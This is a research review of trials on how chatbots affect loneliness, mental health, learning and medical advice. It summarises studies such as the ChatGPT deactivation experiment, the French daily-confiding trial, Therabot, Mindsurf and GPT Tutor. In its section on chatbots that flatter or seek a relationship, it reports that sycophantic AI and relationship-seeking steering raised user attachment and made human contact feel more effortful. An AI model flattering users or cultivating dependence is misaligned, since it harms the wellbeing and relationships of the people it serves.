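Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had stopped using AI for the experiment were 0.16 SD less lonely than the others, after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. The test result implies a confidence interval from about −0.30 to −0.03, so there's no good evidence that the effect had grown since the experiment. Those who had stopped also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been significant when the experiment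 ended.

### How an assistant could crowd out company

Chatbots could displace human contact in two ways. They could take up time that people would otherwise spend with each other, or they could remove a reason for people to talk. For example, someone who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet may miss hearing about the colleague's weekend. This second kind of displacement could happen even if AI saved people time overall.

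Zhao and colleagues asked participants how their social lives had changed, and used a language model to sort the replies of those who had stopped for two weeks. In 41.5% of replies, people described an improvement, and in 42.3% little or no change. Another 8.8% described worse or mixed results. Some replies gave reasons:

- 18.8% mentioned seeking more contact with others
- 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions
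- 8.5% mentioned feeling more present or genuine in conversation
- 7.7% mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI

Only about one reply in thirteen fits the most distinctive version of the theory, in which people turn back to each other for help. This may be more common than the replies suggest, because people don't always notice small changes in whom they ask. But participants also knew they were in a study of life without AI, and some may have looked for a story to tell about it.

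The researchers also checked whether changes in social life after one week could explain the lower loneliness at the end. They estimated that extra time spent socialising accounted for a reduction of about 0.03 SD, and greater satisfaction with social contact for about 0.05 SD. Both estimates are statistically significant, the first only just. However, the experiment did not randomly assign how much people socialised, so something else could have affected both their social life and their loneliness. Good news that week, for example, might have led someone to go out more and also made them feel less lonely.

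After people stopped using AI, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more. Early adopters may also differ from later users in other ways. If each minute with a chatbot replaced a minute of company, as a simple displacement theory implies, people who used AI for more time each day should have benefited more from stopping, but they did not. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and inaccurate estimates could hide a real pattern.

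Displacement also affects people outside the experiment. A colleague who gets an extra question may enjoy the conversation or resent the interruption, and a friend may be glad to be asked for a recipe. The researchers didn't measure these people's well-being or how much the participants got done. The two groups worked for about the same number of hours, but people without an assistant could have finished less in that time.

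### How much the result can bear

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times the one they found. Surveying each person several times made the experiment more precise than that suggests, but an estimate still had to exceed about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant, and theirs was only slightly larger. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant reduction in loneliness would have overstated it by more than 75%. Small real effects often look larger in the first study to find them, so it would not be surprising if a repeat of this one found less than 0.10 SD.

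Uneven dropout can also undo some of the benefit of random assignment. In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Pay probably explains much of the difference, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly sociable, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would seem more helpful than it was. If the loneliest people left, the bias would go the other way.

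Dropout seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. About one in seven of those who finished in the two-week group would probably have dropped out had they been in the one-day group. For dropout alone to produce a difference of 0.10 SD, these people would have had to improve by about 0.7 SD more than the others. A smaller difference could still account for part of the result. The researchers used standard statistical corrections for dropout, but these work well only if the survey data capture how leavers differed from stayers.

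The main analysis also departed from the plan the team had registered before the experiment. They had planned to compare loneliness at the end, adjusting for loneliness at the start, but instead used a model that draws on all five surveys. This model has the advantage of using more of the data. However, researchers who can choose a model after seeing their results have more chances of finding something significant, which is why they register plans. The team disclosed the change and reports that an analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction.

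Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, so some may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. Their mood scores didn't improve, though, which is one reason to doubt that expectations explain the whole result. People who wanted to make life without AI sound good could easily have said they felt happier too.

However, the participants' reports may have been unreliable. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group, a difference of 0.43 SD. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, ChatGPT use did not differ significantly between the two groups. These data cover fewer people and only one assistant, so they don't prove that anyone exaggerated. But the results on loneliness and time with friends come entirely from surveys, with no similar record to check them against.

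The $40 limit mainly affects whom the result applies to. A programmer who depends on AI to do her job, or a blind user who relies on it to describe photographs, might want at least several hundred dollars to stop using it, which would have ruled them out. The experiment therefore left out many of the people who would lose most from giving up AI, so its average can't represent all users.

OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not favour ChatGPT.

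Despite these problems, the experiment provides moderate evidence that heavy everyday use of AI makes some people slightly lonelier, but much weaker evidence that they would be better off overall without it.

### When people have to confide in a chatbot every day

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran the reverse experiment on a much larger scale. They asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part, about half in each group.

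Before the main trial, the economists wrote a plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), which gave good reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking through worries with a chatbot might help people to understand and manage them, which could also improve their relationships. But it might also encourage people to dwell on their problems, and they might turn to a chatbot instead of friends because it is always available.

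The results were worse than the economists' hopeful scenario on every kind of outcome. Compared with the control group, people who confided in AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and reported feeling more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

This is stronger evidence than a single significant result. The economists had named their outcomes in advance, and the changes in people's feelings fit the changes in what they did. The economists also compared everyone assigned to the daily conversations with everyone in the control group, whether or not they followed the instructions. This usually makes an effect look smaller, because the comparison includes people who never had the conversations.

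Fréget and colleagues planned for about 8,000 people to finish the trial, enough to detect effects of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a result could be statistically significant and still too small for most people to notice. Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, and the economists had to rely on participants' reports because they never saw the conversations. Someone who had to discuss her feelings every day for a month may have become more aware of being lonely without becoming lonelier. That explanation is less plausible for the extra dinners eaten alone, which are easier to count.

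The trial also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of being told to have a personal conversation. If the control group had written about their feelings in a diary every day, they might have started to dwell on their problems too. Fréget told Osmonbekov that he could imagine an AI conversation reinforcing grievances and leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend, but the trial did not establish this explanation.

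### Why heavier use doesn't prove harm

An earlier trial can't show that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, though people often cite it as evidence of this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a kind of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some got a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

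The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people using either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people using text, after the researchers adjusted for how long they talked. This adjustment partly undoes the random assignment, because people talked for longer with the voice versions, averaging 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was an unusually keen text user, but the adjustment compares them with ordinary voice users. A revised version from October 2025 reports no significant effects of the type of chatbot or conversation.

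The trial had about 109 people in each of its nine combinations, so it could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in the deactivation experiment. It also had no group without a chatbot. On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how long to use it rather than being assigned an amount, and their average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

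Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for anything that happened later. If a woman's relationship ended in the second week and she felt lonelier, saw fewer people and talked to the chatbot more, her data would look just like those of someone the chatbot had made lonely. The adjustment also can't fully remove the differences that existed at the start, because one short questionnaire measures loneliness only roughly.

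Researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random to find out whether longer use causes harm. The French trial came close by encouraging half of its participants to have more personal conversations. Its results make it more plausible that such conversations cause harm, but they don't show that the heavy users in Fang's study were lonely because of ChatGPT.

### Company for fifteen minutes and for two weeks

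Chatbots look much better when researchers ask people how they feel straight after a conversation. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran several studies of chatbots as company. In one, described in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, they varied how the chatbot behaved. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, one that was helpful but showed no empathy reduced it a little, and a friendly, upbeat and empathetic one reduced it most. Fifteen minutes with the empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person would.

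All three groups spent time typing to a machine, so if people had felt better just because they had a break or something new to do, the useless chatbot should have helped too. In another study, people talked to the friendly chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week and again reported feeling less lonely. One participant said it was amazing to have "someone (or something, I guess)" who listened.

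A warm chatbot can probably relieve loneliness for a short time, which helps someone who is awake and miserable at three in the morning. But a person can feel better after every conversation without having more friends after a month.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which the university's researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities: texting another first-year student chosen at random, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the fall in loneliness at about 9%.

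In the newsletter BrainPost, Metko reports that both the chatbot and the other student reduced negative mood compared with the journal. But the chatbot didn't make the students feel less alone.

Metko also mentions that the paired students met in person at the start. They therefore got both a daily text message and an introduction to someone on campus they could have lunch with, while the chatbot group got only the messages. The trial is good evidence that a university should introduce new students to each other before it offers them a chatbot, but weaker evidence that a person's text messages are themselves better than a chatbot's.

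With roughly 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit of the chatbot. The same is true of *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which involved 183 people. It found no significant overall effect of talking to a companion chatbot on loneliness, relationships or social health compared with a control group. Neither trial found the harm that Fréget and colleagues did, but both were too small to rule out a similar harm.

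### Chatbots that flatter or seek a relationship

How a chatbot behaves might matter as much as how long people spend with it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with its users. They used a steering vector, which is a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with some behaviour, in this case relationship-seeking. Adding more or less of the pattern while the model runs strengthens or weakens the behaviour. This allows a finer comparison than giving one group a cold chatbot and another a warm one.

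Users liked the relationship-seeking versions at first. Over four weeks they liked them less, but they showed more signs of attachment and became more interested in future AI companionship. A month of use did not clearly improve their psychological or social health. Judging a chatbot by whether people return to it is therefore a problem, because they may come to want its company more even as they enjoy it less.

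Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI, which flatters people and agrees with them too readily, makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. This would be another way for a chatbot to displace human company, even if people spent little time using it. After enough agreement from a chatbot, you may find it hard work to talk to a friend who says you were wrong in an argument with your sister, even though the friend may be more useful.

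Zhao and colleagues observe that these two studies, like their own, found little evidence of changes in overall psychological well-being. Social life seems to change sooner than general well-being. A month may be too short for having slightly fewer social plans to make someone unhappy, or the change may be too small to matter for most people.

### Why the results differ

The trials seem to conflict, but they asked different people to do different things and compared them with different alternatives:

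| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one chat | People given a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes | Less friendly chatbots, or talking to a person | Lower after a friendly chat, about as with a person |
| UBC, two weeks | New students given a supportive chatbot | Texting another student, or a journal | No better than the journal, worse than a student |
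| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Adults given ChatGPT | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues, four weeks | French adults asked to confide in AI daily | Carrying on as usual | Higher with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks | Regular ChatGPT users who stopped | Stopping for one day | Lower without AI |

The timing of the survey explains much of the gap between De Freitas and colleagues' results and those of the longer trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening chat makes a man one point less lonely for an hour, but because of it he doesn't phone a friend, which makes him a tenth of a point lonelier for his other fifteen waking hours. A researcher who surveys him right after the chat will record a one-point improvement. Over the whole day he is worse off, because the chat relieved one point-hour of loneliness and the missed call added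 1.5. Both kinds of study could therefore be right about the same person.

A trial's result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot can be better than nothing but worse than a friend, so it could do well in one trial and badly in another. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. The British Columbia trial is relevant to a university choosing between a chatbot and a scheme for introducing students. For a night-shift worker with nobody to call at that hour, a journal is a fairer comparison, and the British Columbia students who used the chatbot were at least in a better mood than those who kept a journal. In the French trial, the control group could carry on as usual, including seeing friends and using AI for other things, so the trial measures the effect of adding personal conversations with AI to ordinary life, not the effect of AI as a whole.

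People's reasons for using a chatbot probably matter too. Fréget and colleagues gave the same instruction to a broad sample of adults, many of whom might never have chosen to discuss their feelings with software. People who choose to do so may benefit more, or may be more vulnerable to its effects. New students are also unusual because they are surrounded by people who want to make friends, so they benefit especially from human contact. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot scheme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but people who live alone and can't easily go out have less company for a chatbot to displace.

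The effects of starting and stopping AI use may also not be exact opposites. A regular user who stops has to find other ways to get things done and may, within two weeks, start asking colleagues for help again, whereas a new user hasn't yet lost that habit. Even so, the large French trial and the deactivation experiment both linked more AI use to more loneliness and less time with other people. This makes it less likely that a flaw particular to either design produced the result, though participants in both studies knew what they were testing.

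The two experiments also studied different uses. The French participants talked about their personal lives, while the American ones had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. So only the deactivation experiment, with its small effect and uneven dropout, bears directly on how most people use an assistant. A more informative trial would give an assistant to people who don't have one, let them use it however they like, and compare them for several months with people who still have none. Recruiting for such a trial gets harder every year because fewer people are without an assistant.

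## Chatbots built for therapy, teaching and medical advice

In the French trial, people confided in whatever AI tool they liked, and nobody had set the tool up for that purpose. Most purpose-built chatbots run on the same models as general assistants, so if they do more good, the reason is probably how people deploy the model rather than how it was trained.

### Short exercises with a chatbot

Schöne, Salecha and colleagues, in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, tested four such chatbots on 2,922 people. Each chatbot led an exercise taken from psychological research: savouring a good experience, expressing gratitude to a friend or relative, reflecting on what gives life meaning, or retelling one's life as a "hero's journey". Another group talked to a control chatbot. Each person had one conversation, which lasted 8 to 10 minutes on average, according to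 *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers.

People in all four exercise groups reported better mood, more meaning in life, higher life satisfaction, and less anxiety and depressed mood than the control group. The control group also typed to a chatbot, so the novelty of using one can't explain the difference. But no group did the exercises without AI, so they might have worked just as well on paper.

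These gains are short-term and may not last, like those from the fifteen-minute companion chats. Schöne and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to all emotional support from AI.

A longer trial tested an app called Flourish, whose chatbot, Sunnie, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to either use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. They asked students in the app group to use it at least twice a week. Sunnie asks how a student feels, discusses it with them and suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk.

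By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive feelings than the other students. Loneliness fell in both groups, as you would expect when people are making new friends, but it fell faster among students with the app. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Most of the students were well to begin with, so they had less room to improve on those measures.

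The completion rates give little cause for concern, since 74% of the app group and 70% of the waiting list answered the last survey. The statistics are less solid, because several of the improvements, including those in loneliness, resilience and mindfulness, were only just statistically significant. The researchers examined about a dozen outcomes, so one or two of the smaller improvements could easily be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas, who led the studies of companion chatbots, advises the company and owns shares in it.

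Flourish users became less lonely, while people in the French trial who confided in AI every day became lonelier. This may be because Sunnie prompts people to do things with others. But the Flourish users were American students, whose lives differ from the average French adult's, and they used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. Those differences could also explain the results, and no trial has tested both kinds of chatbot in one group of people to see which explanation is right.

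### Therapy chatbots and waiting lists

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, is meant for people with a diagnosable condition. Its developers wrote instructions for a general model and trained it further on therapy conversations that experts had prepared, so its specialisation comes partly from training. Their 2025 trial involved 210 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot as much as they liked for four weeks, with daily reminders, while the other half were on a waiting list. Participants answered another survey four weeks later, and only seven dropped out.

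The most quoted result is a 51% average fall in symptoms among people with depression, which comes from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). That figure compares the same people before and after, so it credits Therabot with every improvement, whatever the cause. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial on a mental health research blog, gives the figures for both groups. They come from a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27:

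| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

People on the waiting list improved by about half as much as people given Therabot. Depression comes and goes, and people tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, so many would have felt better a month or two later anyway. The difference of 3.7 points between the two groups is still substantial.

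*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults who used a chatbot trained for mental health. Their depression fell by 0.93 SD in ten weeks, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of that fall the chatbot caused. Even with natural recovery included, 57% of participants followed a path the researchers classed as not responding.

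Comparing an app's users with people on a waiting list accounts for natural recovery, but not for other explanations. People given an app know that they are getting help and may expect to feel better, while people told to wait may be disappointed, or may put off looking for help elsewhere because their turn is coming. These effects would make the app look more effective than it is. Above all, the comparison can only show that a chatbot is better than waiting, not whether a self-help book, a weekly phone call or an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT would have helped as much.

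Staff in the Dartmouth trial read Therabot's messages after it sent them. According to The Mental Elf, they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. A company that released Therabot without this supervision would be offering a different treatment from the one the trial tested.

### Six months with an app in Mexico

The strongest evidence on therapy chatbots comes from *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026), a trial with 1,964 women in Mexico. The researchers recruited women in psychological distress through Facebook and Instagram and excluded those with high incomes or graduate education. Half the women received an app called Mindsurf at the start, and the other half received it six months later. Mindsurf's chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches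 people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The app's makers restrict the chatbot to conversations about mental health and use a second AI system to look for signs of acute distress.

Over the six months, the app improved mental health by 0.29 SD, a modest effect similar to some estimates for conventional therapy. Among women offered the app, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those still waiting for it. Those offered the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night, felt less isolated and missed slightly less work. Severe depression became less common, which somewhat eases the concern that a chatbot might help most people but make a few much worse.

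This trial is better than most in the field. The economists surveyed the women after one, two and six months, and 82% answered the last survey, with no sign that one group dropped out more than the other. The economists had no financial ties to the company. They also ran an extra experiment to test whether the women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Telling some participants what the study expected to find did not make the effect larger.

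The women's use of Mindsurf fell sharply, but the benefit hardly faded. In the first week 82% opened the app, but by the sixth month only about 10% did, and total use averaged about four hours. Angelucci and colleagues also varied how long the women had access. Those with six months used the app 39% more than those with three but were no better off. A plausible explanation is that the women learned a few habits early, such as a sleep routine or a breathing exercise, and kept them up without the app. Falling use of such a product is compatible with success, though a company that depends on subscriptions would count it as a failure.

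The trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of Mindsurf's mood diary, recorded exercises and self-assessment tests. The women who waited could talk to ChatGPT, but the trial did not assign anyone to do so. The trial does show that an app costing about $1 a month per user can help women who have few other options.

### Comparisons with group therapy and routine care

Comparing a chatbot with a therapist is a tougher test than comparing it with a waiting list. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial of 995 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, one group used a chatbot called Kai, another attended weekly 90-minute group sessions led by psychologists, and a third stayed on a waiting list. Kai reduced anxiety and raised well-being and life satisfaction more than group therapy did. The improvements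 in well-being were still there three months later, although many students had stopped answering by then. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same team, reports a similar pattern among 977 students.

Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, but this was a weak comparison because group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Individual therapy might have done more. The students were also living through a period of national stress, when a tool available late at night may have been unusually helpful. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, so an independent replication would be valuable.

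Pooled trials show smaller benefits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 SD across ten studies with 1,301 participants. Across eight studies of anxiety, the effect was almost exactly zero, and the confidence interval ruled out more than a small benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the large improvements in anxiety that the developers of Kai and Therabot reported. Newer language models may be better at calming people than the chatbots in older trials, or developers may tend to get better results with their own products.

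Another trial tested a chatbot app called Wysa on patients waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that only 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to try it, and researchers randomly assigned 76. Depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Thirty of the 76 dropped out, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The low uptake suggests that a health service offering a mental health app to every patient should expect less interest than studies that recruit through advertisements, because people who answer those advertisements already want an app.

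A single conversation may be enough for some problems. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested one session with a chatbot designed to help people see a lost relationship differently. The study had 254 participants. Those who had the session were less distressed afterwards than those who only filled in a survey, and a smaller advantage remained after a month. The one-month comparison was exploratory and covered only people who had completed the earlier survey.

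Therapy chatbots could do harm by displacing therapists, much as everyday assistants may displace friends, but trials have found mixed effects on whether people seek therapy. In Mexico, women with the app became 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, and people in the structured-dialogue study became more interested in seeing one. Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to see one. An app may teach people who had never considered therapy what it involves, or help others enough that they see no need for it. A fall in demand for therapists therefore isn't necessarily harmful, unless the people who stay away need more help than a chatbot can give.

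### Hints, answers and exams

Researchers can measure what students have learned with a chatbot by taking it away and setting a test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used GPT Base, a plain version of GPT-4. A second group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of the solution. A third group practised without AI.

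An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the main results:

| Compared with no AI | Practice, with AI available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (plain) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% higher | About the same |

The plain version made students seem better at maths but left them worse at it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students copied answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them. They didn't realise how little they had learned, so a survey about whether the chatbot helped would not have detected the harm.

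This is some of the clearest evidence that how a model is deployed matters, since both groups had the same model and only the version with hints avoided most of the harm. GPT Tutor more than doubled students' performance during practice, but it didn't raise their exam scores above those of students who had no AI. Hints weren't the only difference between the two versions, because GPT Tutor also drew on the teachers' knowledge of each problem, and GPT Base sometimes got the answer wrong.

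Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool:

| How the experiment steered learners | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Written guidance, first study | +0.22 SD |
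| A prompt that withholds answers (the Turkish trial) | +0.18 SD |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| A tutor with built-in support, against ordinary ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Written guidance, second study | No improvement |

Four of the six approaches helped, and two of those, asking students to take notes and telling them how to use a chatbot well, required no changes to the software. Both change what the student does, which may be why they help, and why hints do too. But in the second study of written guidance, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot and did no better in the exam, so a change in behaviour doesn't always lead to more learning.

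### When ordinary ChatGPT helps people learn

An ordinary assistant can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use a ChatGPT account with no special instructions. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, this group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the other students. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 SD), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They had also enjoyed the work a little more.

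Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, which was more common among students with AI. Without the students who broke the rules, the estimates are between 0.15 and 0.27 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating then can't explain the gain a week later.

The way students used ChatGPT may explain why it helped here when GPT Base had done harm in Turkey. In the chat logs, about 61% of the students who used AI only worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and just 9% only had it do the work for them. That 9% got much higher essay marks at first, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who delegated may have been less interested in the subject to begin with.

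The conditions of the US experiment also discouraged shortcuts. The students sat in a supervised room, knew a test was coming, and were paid according to how well they did, so they had little to gain from finishing fast. A teenager with homework and a free evening has good reason to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on homework as everyone else did just as well in exams, while the loss was concentrated among those who finished fastest. The US result is therefore better evidence about ChatGPT as a study aid than about its use at home.

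*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria that used another kind of supervision. Secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant then running on GPT-4, in a six-week after-school programme. Teachers introduced each session and guided the students' use of the tool. The programme raised English scores by 0.23 SD and scores on a wider test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, by 0.31 SD.

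Those are good results for six weeks, in a country where many families can't afford private tuition. However, the comparison group had no after-school classes. Students in the programme got extra hours of English and a teacher's attention as well as Copilot, and the trial can't separate the effects of the three. A government can use the result to decide whether to pay for the whole programme, but not whether to add Copilot to classes it already runs.

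### The largest teaching trials of 2026

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors directly with human tutors. It randomly assigned students to an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for US graduate schools, with either an AI model or an experienced tutor on a video call. A control group watched unrelated videos. The AI tutors were general models given two short prompts, so they were only lightly adapted for teaching. The analysis covers 2,383 people.

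Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than the control group, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with human tutors improved by about 0.6 points more than those with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Northcutt and colleagues call the two equivalent, but their definition was generous. It allowed a gap of up to 4.1 points, when the benefit of human tutoring was less than 7. The confidence interval is tighter than that and suggests AI provided at least about two-thirds of the human benefit. The evidence of equivalence was good for maths but not for the verbal questions.

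One of the cheapest models cost about 7 cents for the session, compared with the researchers' estimate of $75 an hour for a human tutor. At that price, a student who can't afford a human tutor would gain a lot even from an AI tutor that was two-thirds as good. But students took the test immediately after the lesson, so we don't know how much they remembered a month later. Students in an hour-long study also have no temptation to do something else, and the researchers excluded those who made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. The researchers work for Handshake AI, which ran the study on its own platform.

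Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed students through whole courses. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each lecturer designed AI tools for their own class, and the researchers helped build them. Many lecturers made coaches that asked questions before explaining anything, while others made practice tutors or simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to get their tools at once and others to get them a term later.

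Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD in an analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in one that compared whole classes. The confidence intervals are wide, from almost zero to more than 0.5 SD, because the researchers randomised classes and had only 44 class-terms of exam results from the experiment itself. Lecturers who volunteer to redesign a course may also teach it with more energy that term, which could explain part of the gain.

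Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ChatGPT at home, as most students now can. If so, the trial measured what a purpose-built tool adds when students already have a general assistant, which is close to the comparison that matters most. This interpretation is tentative because the trial didn't record how much either group used ChatGPT.

The students learned more but were no happier with their courses. They rated the classes with AI slightly lower, though the difference was not significant. When a survey asked them directly, sixteen times as many said the AI tools had improved their education as said the tools had worsened it, but fewer than half of the students responded.

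### Doctors, patients and medical advice

A medical AI system can do very well in tests without helping anyone who uses it. Microsoft's MAI-DxO (the letters stand for "diagnostic orchestrator") is a purpose-built system that coordinates general language models. In a study in *Science*, Microsoft's researchers gave it and a group of generalist physicians simulated cases, in which they had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports these results:

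| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials. This makes the comparison fairer than in an earlier version of the study, where they couldn't and got only 20% right. Even so, most generalists would refer the hardest cases to a specialist.

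*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) compared OpenAI's o3 model by itself with the same model in MAI-DxO, where it played a panel of doctors who proposed diagnoses, chose tests and challenged each other. Accuracy was almost the same, at about 80%, but the panel's tests cost about 70% less. The model supplied most of the diagnostic skill, and the design stopped it from ordering unnecessary tests.

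Unlike a simulated patient, who answers every question accurately, a frightened person at home may not know which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models with members of the public. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

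When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%, which was no better than the people without AI.

Problems in the conversations kept participants from benefiting fully from what the models knew. People left out important symptoms. The models mentioned the right condition in most conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people who described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain received opposite advice. The models were from 2024, and current ones know more and may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully.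 But a higher score on the kind of test used for MAI-DxO wouldn't show that these problems had been solved, because that test doesn't involve members of the public.

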